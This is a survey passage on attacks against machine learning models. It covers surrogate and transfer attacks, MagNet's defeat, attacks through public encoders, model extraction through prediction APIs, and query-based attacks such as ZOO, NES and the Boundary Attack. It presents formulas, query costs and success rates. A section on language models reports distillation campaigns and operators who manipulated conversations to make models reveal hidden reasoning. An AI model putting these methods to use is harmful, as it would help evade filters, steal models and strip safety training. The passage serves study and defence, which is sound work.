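The test was kind to the defence. Each example targeted a single autoencoder, and the attack's confidence setting κ was 0, so the examples barely crossed the classifier's border. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked many autoencoders at once, much as Liu and colleagues had attacked several classifiers. They trained 32 of their own, different from the 16 that the defender would use, and solved

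minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ(x′) is the image after reformer j, and ℓ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the chosen wrong label. Dⱼ is the score of detector j and τⱼ is its threshold, so the last term is zero when every detector accepts the image. The attackers made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, and raised κ to 1. Both changes leave a margin for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's.

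The targeted attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet did make the attacker change the images more, raising the average L2 distance from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who trains a few dozen autoencoders learns roughly what the secret ones do, because autoencoders trained on similar pictures for the same purpose behave alike. The comparison with cryptography therefore fails, since holding 32 wrong keys does not help anyone read a message. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone claiming grey-box security to test it with attacks built on a copy of the defence, not on an undefended model. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that even the weaker black-box claim did not fully hold, because attacks that measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes got past MagNet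 without any knowledge of the defence.

### Which secrets protect a model?

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, replaced the single word "grey-box" with four separate questions, whose initials give their framework its name:

- Features: which of the model's input features does the attacker know?
- Algorithm: how much does the attacker know about the learning algorithm, the architecture and the weights?
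- Instances: which training examples does the attacker have?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change?

Conference slides by Suciu apply these questions to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Its training data are public, and an attacker could guess that it uses a linear classifier, but not what its parameters are. Some features come from the app's manifest, a file that lists details such as the permissions the app requests. Others come from analysis of the program code, and an attacker may not know these or may find them hard to change.

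Most earlier studies of transfer had varied only the architecture or the training data. Security companies, according to Suciu and colleagues, more often keep features secret. To compare the four limits, they ran JSMA, a targeted evasion attack that changes a small number of pixels, against an MNIST network, with 100 attempts in each setting:

| Limit on the attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
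|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Features: 32% of the image unknown | 67% | 3% |
| Features: 62% of the image unknown | 86% | 7% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set known | 93% | 18% |
| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
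| Leverage: can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Every gap in the attacker's knowledge of the target cut the success rate to 20% or less, though results in the attacker's own tests still looked excellent. An earlier study had found over 80% success when the surrogate and target had different architectures. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to how that study chose the surrogate's training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target.

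This is weak evidence that partial knowledge helps an attacker little. The experiments tested only JSMA against one small digit classifier, and each attack used a single surrogate network. Targeted examples from a single surrogate transfer poorly even between large ImageNet models, and the defeat of MagNet showed that an attacker can gain a lot by using many surrogates.

Suciu and colleagues also applied the limits to StingRay, their own poisoning attack, and the results depended heavily on the task. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, StingRay succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% under the various limits. On Drebin, it succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge, 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. Uncertainty about the algorithm reduced success on Drebin less, to between 33% and 35%. When the attacker could alter only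 the features from the manifest, the rate was between 12% and 32%, depending on how much training data the attacker had.

These results suggest that secrecy helps when the attacker cannot rebuild what is hidden. Anyone with similar data can train a stand-in for secret weights, including the weights of a defence. A malware detector that also uses a private reputation score for each file is harder to copy, because the attacker does not have the data behind the score. Image classifiers use only pixels as features, so much less about them can be kept secret. Because secrets get out, a useful evaluation also measures how well the defence works once the attacker knows them. Meng and Chen measured this for their reformer and found that it gave almost no protection.

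### Students of a public teacher

Training a large network takes more data and computing power than most companies have, so many owners of image classifiers adapt a public network (the teacher) to their own task and keep the result (the student) private. The student copies every layer of the teacher except the last, gets a new last layer for its own classes, and then trains on the owner's data. During this training the first K layers are often frozen, meaning that their weights don't change. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports that a student of the face recognition network VGG-Face reached 93% accuracy with ten photographs of each of 65 people, while the same architecture with random starting weights did hardly better than guessing.

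Their attacker has the teacher's weights and knows how many layers the owner froze, but cannot see the student's weights or training data and sends it no test queries. The attacker takes a source image xₛ and an image xₜ from the class that the student should wrongly report, and solves

minimise D( T_K(x′), T_K(xₜ) ) subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

T_K(x) is the output of the teacher's layer K, and D is the L2 distance between two such outputs. The budget P limits d, a measure of visible structural difference called DSSIM, which is 0 for identical images and at most 1. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if x′ and xₜ produce the same output at the last frozen layer, the student gives them the same label, whatever its later layers have learned. The attacker cannot match the output exactly within a small budget, so they get as close as possible. For an untargeted attack, Wang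 and colleagues tried five target images and kept the closest match.

| Student's task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Wang and colleagues set the perturbation limit for each task by eye, so that people would not notice the changes. The perfect untargeted score on irises overstates how well the method works, because almost any noise made that student model misclassify. On the face task, targeted success fell to about 1% when they matched layer 10 or an earlier one, since early layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visible changes.

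They also tried plain transfer, using the Carlini-Wagner attack to make the teacher misclassify an image among its own classes. Fewer than 0.3% of these examples fooled a student. The student inherits the teacher's features but not its final layer, so an attack has to exploit those features.

An attacker who does not know which teacher the owner used can find out with a few queries, provided that the owner froze everything but the last layer. Before the softmax, such a student computes

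S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the output of the copied layers, and W and B are the weights and biases of the new layer. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues made images that drive T(x) to zero. If the guess is right, only B remains, and its values are nearly the same for every class. They measured the inequality of the outputs with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for wealth and which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1. Across seven students it was at most 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for a wrong one.

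Wang and colleagues then built students by following the tutorials of three machine learning services and libraries. With all but the last layer frozen, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time for Google Cloud ML, 99.4% for Microsoft's CNTK and 88.0% for PyTorch. Freezing those layers was the default for Google but not for Microsoft. Unfreezing every layer of the PyTorch student lowered the success rate only to 87.4%, probably because the tutorial's short, gentle training hardly changed the weights.

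They considered three defences:

- Delete random pixels before classification and take a majority vote over three tries. With about 40% of pixels gone, targeted success on faces fell to 30.3% and accuracy to 91.4%. On irises, losing only 2% of pixels cut accuracy to 52%. An attacker can also include random deletion when building the example.
- Retrain all the layers with an added condition that the student's output at layer K must differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. Targeted success on faces fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, and accuracy from 98.6% to 95.7%. On irises targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose slightly. This also defeated the fingerprinting, but on faces it took two hours of training instead of a few minutes.
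- Train several students from different teachers and let them vote. Wang and colleagues left this for later work, noting that an attacker might target all the teachers together.

Neither of the two defences that Wang and colleagues tested did much against untargeted attacks, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both faces and irises. They saw no clear way to get around the retraining, because an attacker lacks the student's training data. But they did not test an attacker who retrains students on similar data, which is close to how attackers broke MagNet.

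### Public encoders in 2025 and 2026

Later attacks needed even less knowledge of the target. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used no information about the target's classes and lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured which details help an attacker most. They trained 352 classifiers on 21 public encoders (or "backbones") and made about 20,000 comparisons between a target and a surrogate built on the same encoder. Knowing whether the owner had retrained the whole network or only the layers added to the encoder helped most, followed by knowing the owner's data set. Knowing the number of added layers hardly helped.

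A simpler attack did better than almost all of these surrogates. It uses only the public encoder f, and runs PGD to push the features of the altered image away from those of the original:

maximise 1 − cos( f(x), f(x′) )

In a further test on one type of encoder, having the public weights helped the attacker at least as much as knowing every detail of the training without the weights. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the simple attack beats a strong query-based black-box attack, but they allowed that attack only 10 queries per image. They say such attacks need between 1,000 and 100,000, so the comparison is weak evidence that the simple attack is stronger.

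In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to matching an image's features to those of a chosen picture. They call theirs the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, though its objective is nearly the same as the one Wang and colleagues used in 2018. The main novelty is a generator, a network that learns to produce a suitable perturbation for any image, so the attacker does not have to run a new search for each one. The generator has no access to the victim's task or data.

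Lei and colleagues tested what happens when the owner fine-tunes the whole encoder. For five of six encoders, the victim still gave the attacker's chosen label for more than 99% of the images on average, and for the sixth it did so for 84%. They attribute this to fine-tuning barely changing the encoders, as Wang and colleagues had suggested for PyTorch. These encoders were small networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, but the attack also worked on CLIP, which was not fine-tuned, with average rates between 89% and nearly 100% across three data sets. In contrast, Arakelyan and colleagues found that retraining every layer made attacks from surrogates much weaker. How far the weights move probably explains much of the difference, so an owner who unfreezes the encoder cannot assume that they have moved far enough to weaken the attack.

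The same problem affects encoders for EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain) as well as images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) finds that adversarial examples built on a public EEG encoder can fool private models that use it, even if the attacker never queries those models. A weak encoder can therefore expose every system built on it, even if the systems have different owners.

Those owners usually cannot change how someone else trained the encoder, but they control the fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a method for this situation, meant to keep an encoder robust across many tasks after a single tuning, without losing accuracy on clean inputs. Its threat model covers only untargeted attacks, whereas the attack of Lei and colleagues lets an attacker choose the label.

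## How were hosted models attacked by training a copy?

Attacks through a public encoder work only if the owner built the model on one. But a model trained from scratch and kept on a private server still returns outputs for customers' inputs, and in 2016 researchers showed that an attacker can train a surrogate model on those outputs.

By 2016, several companies sold machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded labelled examples, the provider automatically trained a model on them, and the customer sent new inputs over the internet to get predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) looked at five such services. Amazon and Google did not let users download the trained model, and Google did not say which training algorithm it used. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction.

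### A surrogate trained on the target's labels

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker who sees only the target's final label for each input and knows nothing about its architecture, weights or training data. The attacker can't send every possible image, since M pixels with K possible values each give K^M images. Surrogates trained on random noise labeled by the target failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs.

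Their attack instead starts from a few real examples:

1. Collect a small seed set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make new images from the old ones, add them to the set and go back to step 3.

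After a few rounds the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate, here the fast gradient sign method, and sends the results to the target in the hope that they transfer. Step 5 is called Jacobian-based augmentation:

Sᵨ₊₁ = { x + λ · sign( J(x)[Õ(x)] ) : x ∈ Sᵨ } ∪ Sᵨ

Sᵨ is the set of images after ρ rounds, and Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to x. The Jacobian J(x) lists how fast each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each pixel, and the square brackets pick out the output for that label. With λ = 0.1, each image in the set produces a new one with its pixels moved up or down by 0.1, in the direction that most affects the surrogate's confidence in the label. The target's labels for the new images help to place the surrogate's borders between classes, which matter more to the attacker than the surrogate's accuracy.

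Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ images, and each image costs one query. A seed set of 100 grows to 800 after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. After σ normal rounds, the attacker draws κ images per round and alters only those, for a total of

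n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. The companion paper also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, because steps that are always in the same direction eventually push pixels out of their permitted range. Against a neural network, reversing the sign raised the surrogate's agreement with the target from 78% to 89% of test digits. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 83%, but this was still higher than with the original method and took far fewer queries.

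### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For a realistic test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online deep learning service. After 36 hours they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design they could neither see nor change. They then trained a surrogate using 150 seed digits and six rounds of augmentation, which comes to 9,600 queries by the formula above. The surrogate labelled only 81% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits made with the surrogate, at ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

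The seeds came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have made the attack easier, so the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and trained a new surrogate from those. It was less accurate, at 67%, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time. Against a German traffic sign classifier that the researchers had trained locally, the success rate was between 64% and 69%, and the least accurate of three surrogates did as well as the others.

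The attacks on Amazon and Google started from 100 MNIST digits and also used ε = 0.3. The table shows how often each company's model misclassified the adversarial digits for each type of surrogate. The 2,000-query attack used reservoir sampling and the alternating sign.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
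| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Papernot and colleagues had trained all three hosted models themselves, in their own accounts, on small grey images of digits in ten classes, so none of the targets was a commercial product. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and is easy to fool. The Amazon and Google models already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, and a perturbation budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 common for colour photographs. The figures are therefore weak evidence about large commercial classifiers. The researchers expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries.

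They also concluded that the choice of surrogate architecture matters little, but their local tests support this only loosely. At ε = 0.4, nine surrogate designs fooled an MNIST target between 43% and 76% of the time, and the most successful surrogate used the target's own design.

### Surrogates of a different type

Logistic regression could serve as a surrogate because adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. Papernot and colleagues measured this on MNIST with a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin), a decision tree (a sequence of if-else tests) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which gives an image the label of the most similar training image). Of the examples made for logistic regression, 91% fooled the support vector machine and 87% fooled the decision tree. The neural network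 was the hardest to fool, and at most 38% of examples succeeded against it, whichever model they were made for. A vote among all five models was wrong on up to 44% of the examples made for a given model.

The comparison is uneven, because the attack on the decision tree changed images about a tenth as much as the other attacks did. But it shows that lacking a usable gradient does not make a target safe. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow in the tree itself, but can follow a surrogate's. However, trees were harder to copy. With both refinements, a neural network surrogate matched only 49% of the tree's labels, compared with 77% to 83% for the other types of model.

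### Why defensive distillation did not help

The same reasoning explains why the attack got past defensive distillation, a defence Papernot had helped to invent. Distillation makes the network's output nearly flat around its training points, so the fast gradient sign method finds no useful direction there, but the borders between classes are still close by. A surrogate trained on the target's labels learns roughly where those borders are, and its gradient points towards them because the surrogate isn't distilled. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks with three strengths of distillation. The direct attack failed on them, but the surrogate attack succeeded at every strength.

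Adversarial training, also tested on a local MNIST model, gave a more encouraging result. A network trained on fast-gradient examples with ε = 0.15 misclassified 10% of adversarial examples crafted directly against it at ε = 0.3, but 39% of those crafted on a surrogate, a sign of gradient masking. When training used ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack at that size succeeded only 1.3% of the time. However, this test used only one-step attacks, and a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to PGD.

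### Plain noise against Google Cloud Vision

Google also sold access to an image classifier it had trained itself, the Cloud Vision API, which had thousands of possible labels. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, fooled it without a surrogate or optimisation. They added impulse noise, which sets each colour value to 0 with probability p/2, to 255 with probability p/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They started at a noise density p of 5% and raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until none of the returned labels fitted the original image.

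Across 100 ImageNet photographs, the service changed its label at an average noise density of 14.25%, which took about three noisy versions per picture to find. A density of 35% was enough to change the label on all 100. With 10% noise, the service labeled a picture of a teapot "Biology". On 40 photographs of faces, it stopped detecting a face at an average density of 23.8%.

The noise is plainly visible, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. That may not matter to someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter, as long as viewers can still recognise it. The attacker cannot choose which wrong label the service returns, and Hosseini and colleagues found that smoothing the image with a noise filter first mostly restored the original labels. They did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision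 API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had by then become more robust to such changes, but that rotating a picture could still change its labels. Ilyas and colleagues had already attacked the same service with perturbations that they computed from its answers.

### When the copy itself is the aim

Papernot and colleagues used the surrogate to craft adversarial examples, and about 80% agreement with the target was enough. In model extraction, attackers want the copy itself, perhaps to avoid paying for predictions or to learn about private training data, so they need a much closer match. Tramèr and colleagues achieved this by using the confidence scores that most services returned with each label.

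For logistic regression with two classes, the score is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries reveal them all. For example, if a model with two features gives the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores of 0.622, 0.818 and 0.269, the logarithms are about 0.5, 1.5 and −1, so β is about 0.5 and the weights are about 1 and −1.5.

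A ten-class digit model on Amazon with 64 features had 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for $0.07, and their copy agreed with it on every input they tested. Decision trees needed another method because their scores do not vary smoothly. The researchers used each score to identify the branch an input had reached, then changed one feature at a time to find where the input moved to a different branch. This recovered a 26-leaf tree on BigML with 1,150 queries. As in the surrogate attacks, the researchers had trained the hosted models themselves, and the models were small.

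The obvious defence is to withhold the scores and return only labels. Copying a model then took up to 100 times as many queries. A small neural network took 108,200 on average to copy with 99% agreement, and the researchers doubted that an attack needing that many would save money. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than it did with labels alone.

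### Copying language models

Most recent work on copying hosted models concerns language models. The usual method is distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. An attacker can start from an open language model that already writes well, whereas Papernot and colleagues had to train their surrogates from random weights. The copy imitates the original's behaviour but does not recover its weights. However, *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that in 2024 researchers used queries to extract one part of some commercial language models, their projection layers.

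Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named these companies and three others in a joint advisory. The agencies say that the companies spread their requests over many providers and resellers to avoid detection. Papernot and colleagues had already warned that colluding users could hide an attack by dividing the queries among themselves. The number of exchanges does not show how much a copy gained from them.

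A copy can also lose the original's safety training. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that this happened when researchers copied a medical language model using only harmless questions.

Providers now withhold the most useful output, much as Tramèr and colleagues had suggested for confidence scores. For language models, this is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, still got models to reveal this hidden reasoning by manipulating the conversation, without breaking into any system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate and is unlikely to include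 copying that the company did not notice.

Detection is difficult because each query may look ordinary. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of copying a language model and ten defences. Two detectors recognised an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but could hardly distinguish normal traffic from an attack that used questions from public data sets. Some other defences hide a statistical signal in the answers so that the owner can later recognise a copy, but this signal often did not survive the copy's training.

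More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. When a copy was trained plainly on the target's answers, going from 100 queries to 10,000 barely changed its accuracy and made its answers less like the target's. With 1,000 queries, plain training did about as well on standard tests as the best of the more elaborate methods.

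## How can an attack be built from a model's answers alone?

An attacker who trains a surrogate depends on transfer, and examples made for a chosen wrong label often fail to transfer. In 2017 several groups avoided the need for a surrogate by sending altered copies of one image to the target and using each answer to decide how to alter the image next. Score-based attacks of this kind use the confidence scores that come with the labels, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

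If a model returns scores, an attacker can measure the gradient by trial. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised slightly, then with the same value lowered slightly. The difference between the two losses, divided by the distance between the two inputs, is the slope for that value. But the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients for one image.

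### ZOO: a few pixel values at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found ways to avoid measuring the whole gradient. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimising a function by looking only at its values. They started from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which keeps the change to the image small while lowering a loss f. The original loss uses logits, which hosted models rarely return, so they replaced these with the logarithms of the probabilities:

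f(x′) = max( max{log Fᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − log Fₜ(x′), −κ )

Fᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i, and t is the label the attacker wants. The logarithm is needed because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class. If the target's probability rises from 0.0006% to 0.006%, the probability barely changes, but its logarithm rises by 2.3, which is large enough for the attack to use.

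The attack estimates the slope for value i as

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ changes only value i and h is 0.0001. It picks 128 values at random, spends two queries on each, updates those 128 and picks again. On ImageNet it also searches for a much smaller perturbation, 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, and stretches this to the size of the picture. That leaves 3,072 values to choose instead of 268,203. For difficult images the attack later switches to a finer grid of 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. On the finer grids it uses importance sampling, which means that it picks values more often from regions that have already changed a lot. These usually lie around the main object.

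ZOO's untargeted attacks always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Its changes to the images were almost as small as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. Targeted attacks through a surrogate trained by the method of Papernot and colleagues succeeded at most 27% of the time on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. However, the surrogate needed fewer than 5,000 queries in total, while ZOO could make 256,000 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image for each value of the constant c that it tried.

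On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 150 images and stopped each untargeted attack after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images, with L2 changes about three times as large as in the white-box attack. They tried a targeted attack on only one picture, aiming to make the network classify a bagel, which it recognised with 97.0% confidence, as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It took over 2,000 more rounds without importance sampling and failed without the gradual move to finer grids.

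### Natural evolution strategies: random directions

Changing one pixel value barely affects the model's answer, so each of ZOO's queries reveals little. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed every value at once, in random directions. They borrowed the method, natural evolution strategies or NES, from research on optimisation without gradients:

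ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σⱼ [ P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ) ] · uⱼ

P is the probability of the target class, each uⱼ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ is a small step size, here 0.001. The attack tries each direction uⱼ forwards and backwards. If going forwards raises the probability, the sum includes that direction with a positive weight proportional to the rise.

Suppose a picture has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the random direction (1, −0.5) the slope is 2.5, and multiplying the direction by its slope gives (2.5, −1.25). Along (0.2, 1.2) the slope is 1.8, which gives (0.36, 2.16). The average of the two results, about (1.43, 0.46), is a poor estimate of the gradient's size, but both signs are right, and PGD uses only the signs.

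Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. In 268,203 dimensions, such an estimate is very crude. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is typically about 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. But the small correct part adds up from step to step, while the random errors mostly cancel. The attack can therefore take many inaccurate steps using far fewer queries than one accurate gradient would require.

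The test used Inception v3 and 1,000 ImageNet images, with a randomly chosen target label for each image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. When the attacker could see every class's probability, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Many services return scores only for their top few labels. If the target label isn't among them, the attacker has no score to raise. For this partial-information setting, Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of the target class and gradually turned it into the picture they wanted to disguise. The attack alternates between two operations:

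1. Move the image closer to the original picture, as far as possible while the target label stays on the list.
2. Use NES and PGD to raise the target's score, which makes room for the next move.

When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, this succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

In the label-only setting, the model returns no scores, so the attack estimates one by adding a little random noise to the image 50 times and counting how many of the copies still get the target label. This count works as a score because an image well inside the target class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the border. Each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate now needs 50 queries, and the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

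The number of queries matters because services charge for them. Clarifai's detector of indecent images cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the scores, $119 with the top score and $6,480 with labels alone.

Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO. They did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the L2 distance and runs for a fixed number of rounds. The one targeted ImageNet attack in the ZOO paper is consistent with their claim, but it used an image chosen for its difficulty.

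### Google Cloud Vision labels skiers as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues then used the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, the commercial classifier that Hosseini and colleagues had fooled by adding visible noise to images. Google did not publish the list of possible labels. The service returned a varying number of labels for each image, with scores that did not add up to 1.

The service labeled the original photograph of skiers with terms such as "skiing". The attack started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers while keeping "dog" among the labels. A person sees skiers in the final picture, but the service's top label was "Dog", with a score of 91%. It still listed "Snow", "Winter" and "Ice". The L-infinity budget was 0.1, twice the budget used in the ImageNet tests.

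The researchers' group, labsix, published both images in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (December 2017) so that readers could try them on Google's demonstration page. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries. The example shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

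### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, worked on the label-only problem at the same time and also began from an image that the model already labels wrongly. Their method, the Boundary Attack, estimates no gradient. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from a picture of the target class. The attack then walks along the border between right and wrong answers, getting closer to the original picture. Each step has two moves:

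1. Move a short distance in a random direction that keeps the image equally far from the original, and check the label.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and check again. If the label becomes right, undo the move.

The attack adjusts its step lengths. Near a flat border, about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the border curves too much for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It stops when it can get no closer to the original.

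Brendel and colleagues compared the size of the resulting changes with the size of those made by three white-box attacks. One of these, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest border. The table converts their median results for untargeted attacks into the typical (root mean square) change in pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
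|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| DeepFool | 17 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 12 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Boundary Attack | 15 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

An attacker who sees only labels can get about as close to the original image as one who has the model's weights. The ImageNet changes are smaller than one step of the 0-to-255 scale, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so they mainly measure how near the image is to the model's decision boundary. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack needed somewhat larger changes than Carlini-Wagner on all three data sets.

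The attack made up for the missing information by using more queries. On ResNet-50 it ran the network 1.2 million times per image, while Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 runs and 16,000 gradient computations. An attacker who only wants the change to look small can stop much earlier. In one targeted example that started from a picture of a Dalmatian, after about 10,000 queries a person would see only a cat, but the network still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

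The Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, so defences that hide the gradient do not stop it. Brendel and colleagues tried it on networks with defensive distillation, where the fast gradient method fails. Compared with ordinary networks, it needed image changes about 8% larger on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. The attack used only the top name the model returned, and they counted it as successful if the model returned a different name or none. The changes were mostly much larger than on ImageNet networks, with typical shifts of about 8 to 26 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and left slightly visible noise in some pictures. They show five examples for each model but don't report a success rate or the number of queries.

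### Cutting the number of queries

Later attacks needed fewer queries. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, adds a gradient estimate to the Boundary Attack. It finds a point on the border by repeatedly halving the distance between a wrongly labelled image and the original. It then tries random directions from that point, notes which ones give a wrong label, and averages the results to estimate the direction that leads away from the border. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) left out gradient estimation even though they had the model's scores. Their attack picks a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular ones, then adds it to the image or subtracts it. They wrote it in fewer than 20 lines of code and also tested it on Google Cloud Vision.

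The original papers used different models, goals and budgets, so their query counts are hard to compare. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran several targeted attacks on the same ImageNet network, with 50 images and a limit of 100,000 queries.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries in the original paper | Success in the original paper | Median queries in Li and colleagues' test |
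|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (untargeted) | All scores | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% | Not tested |
| NES | All scores | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% | 10,213 |
| NES | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% | Not tested |
| NES | Top label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% | Over 100,000 |
| Boundary Attack (untargeted) | Top label | 1.2 million (mean) | No rate given | 69,509 |

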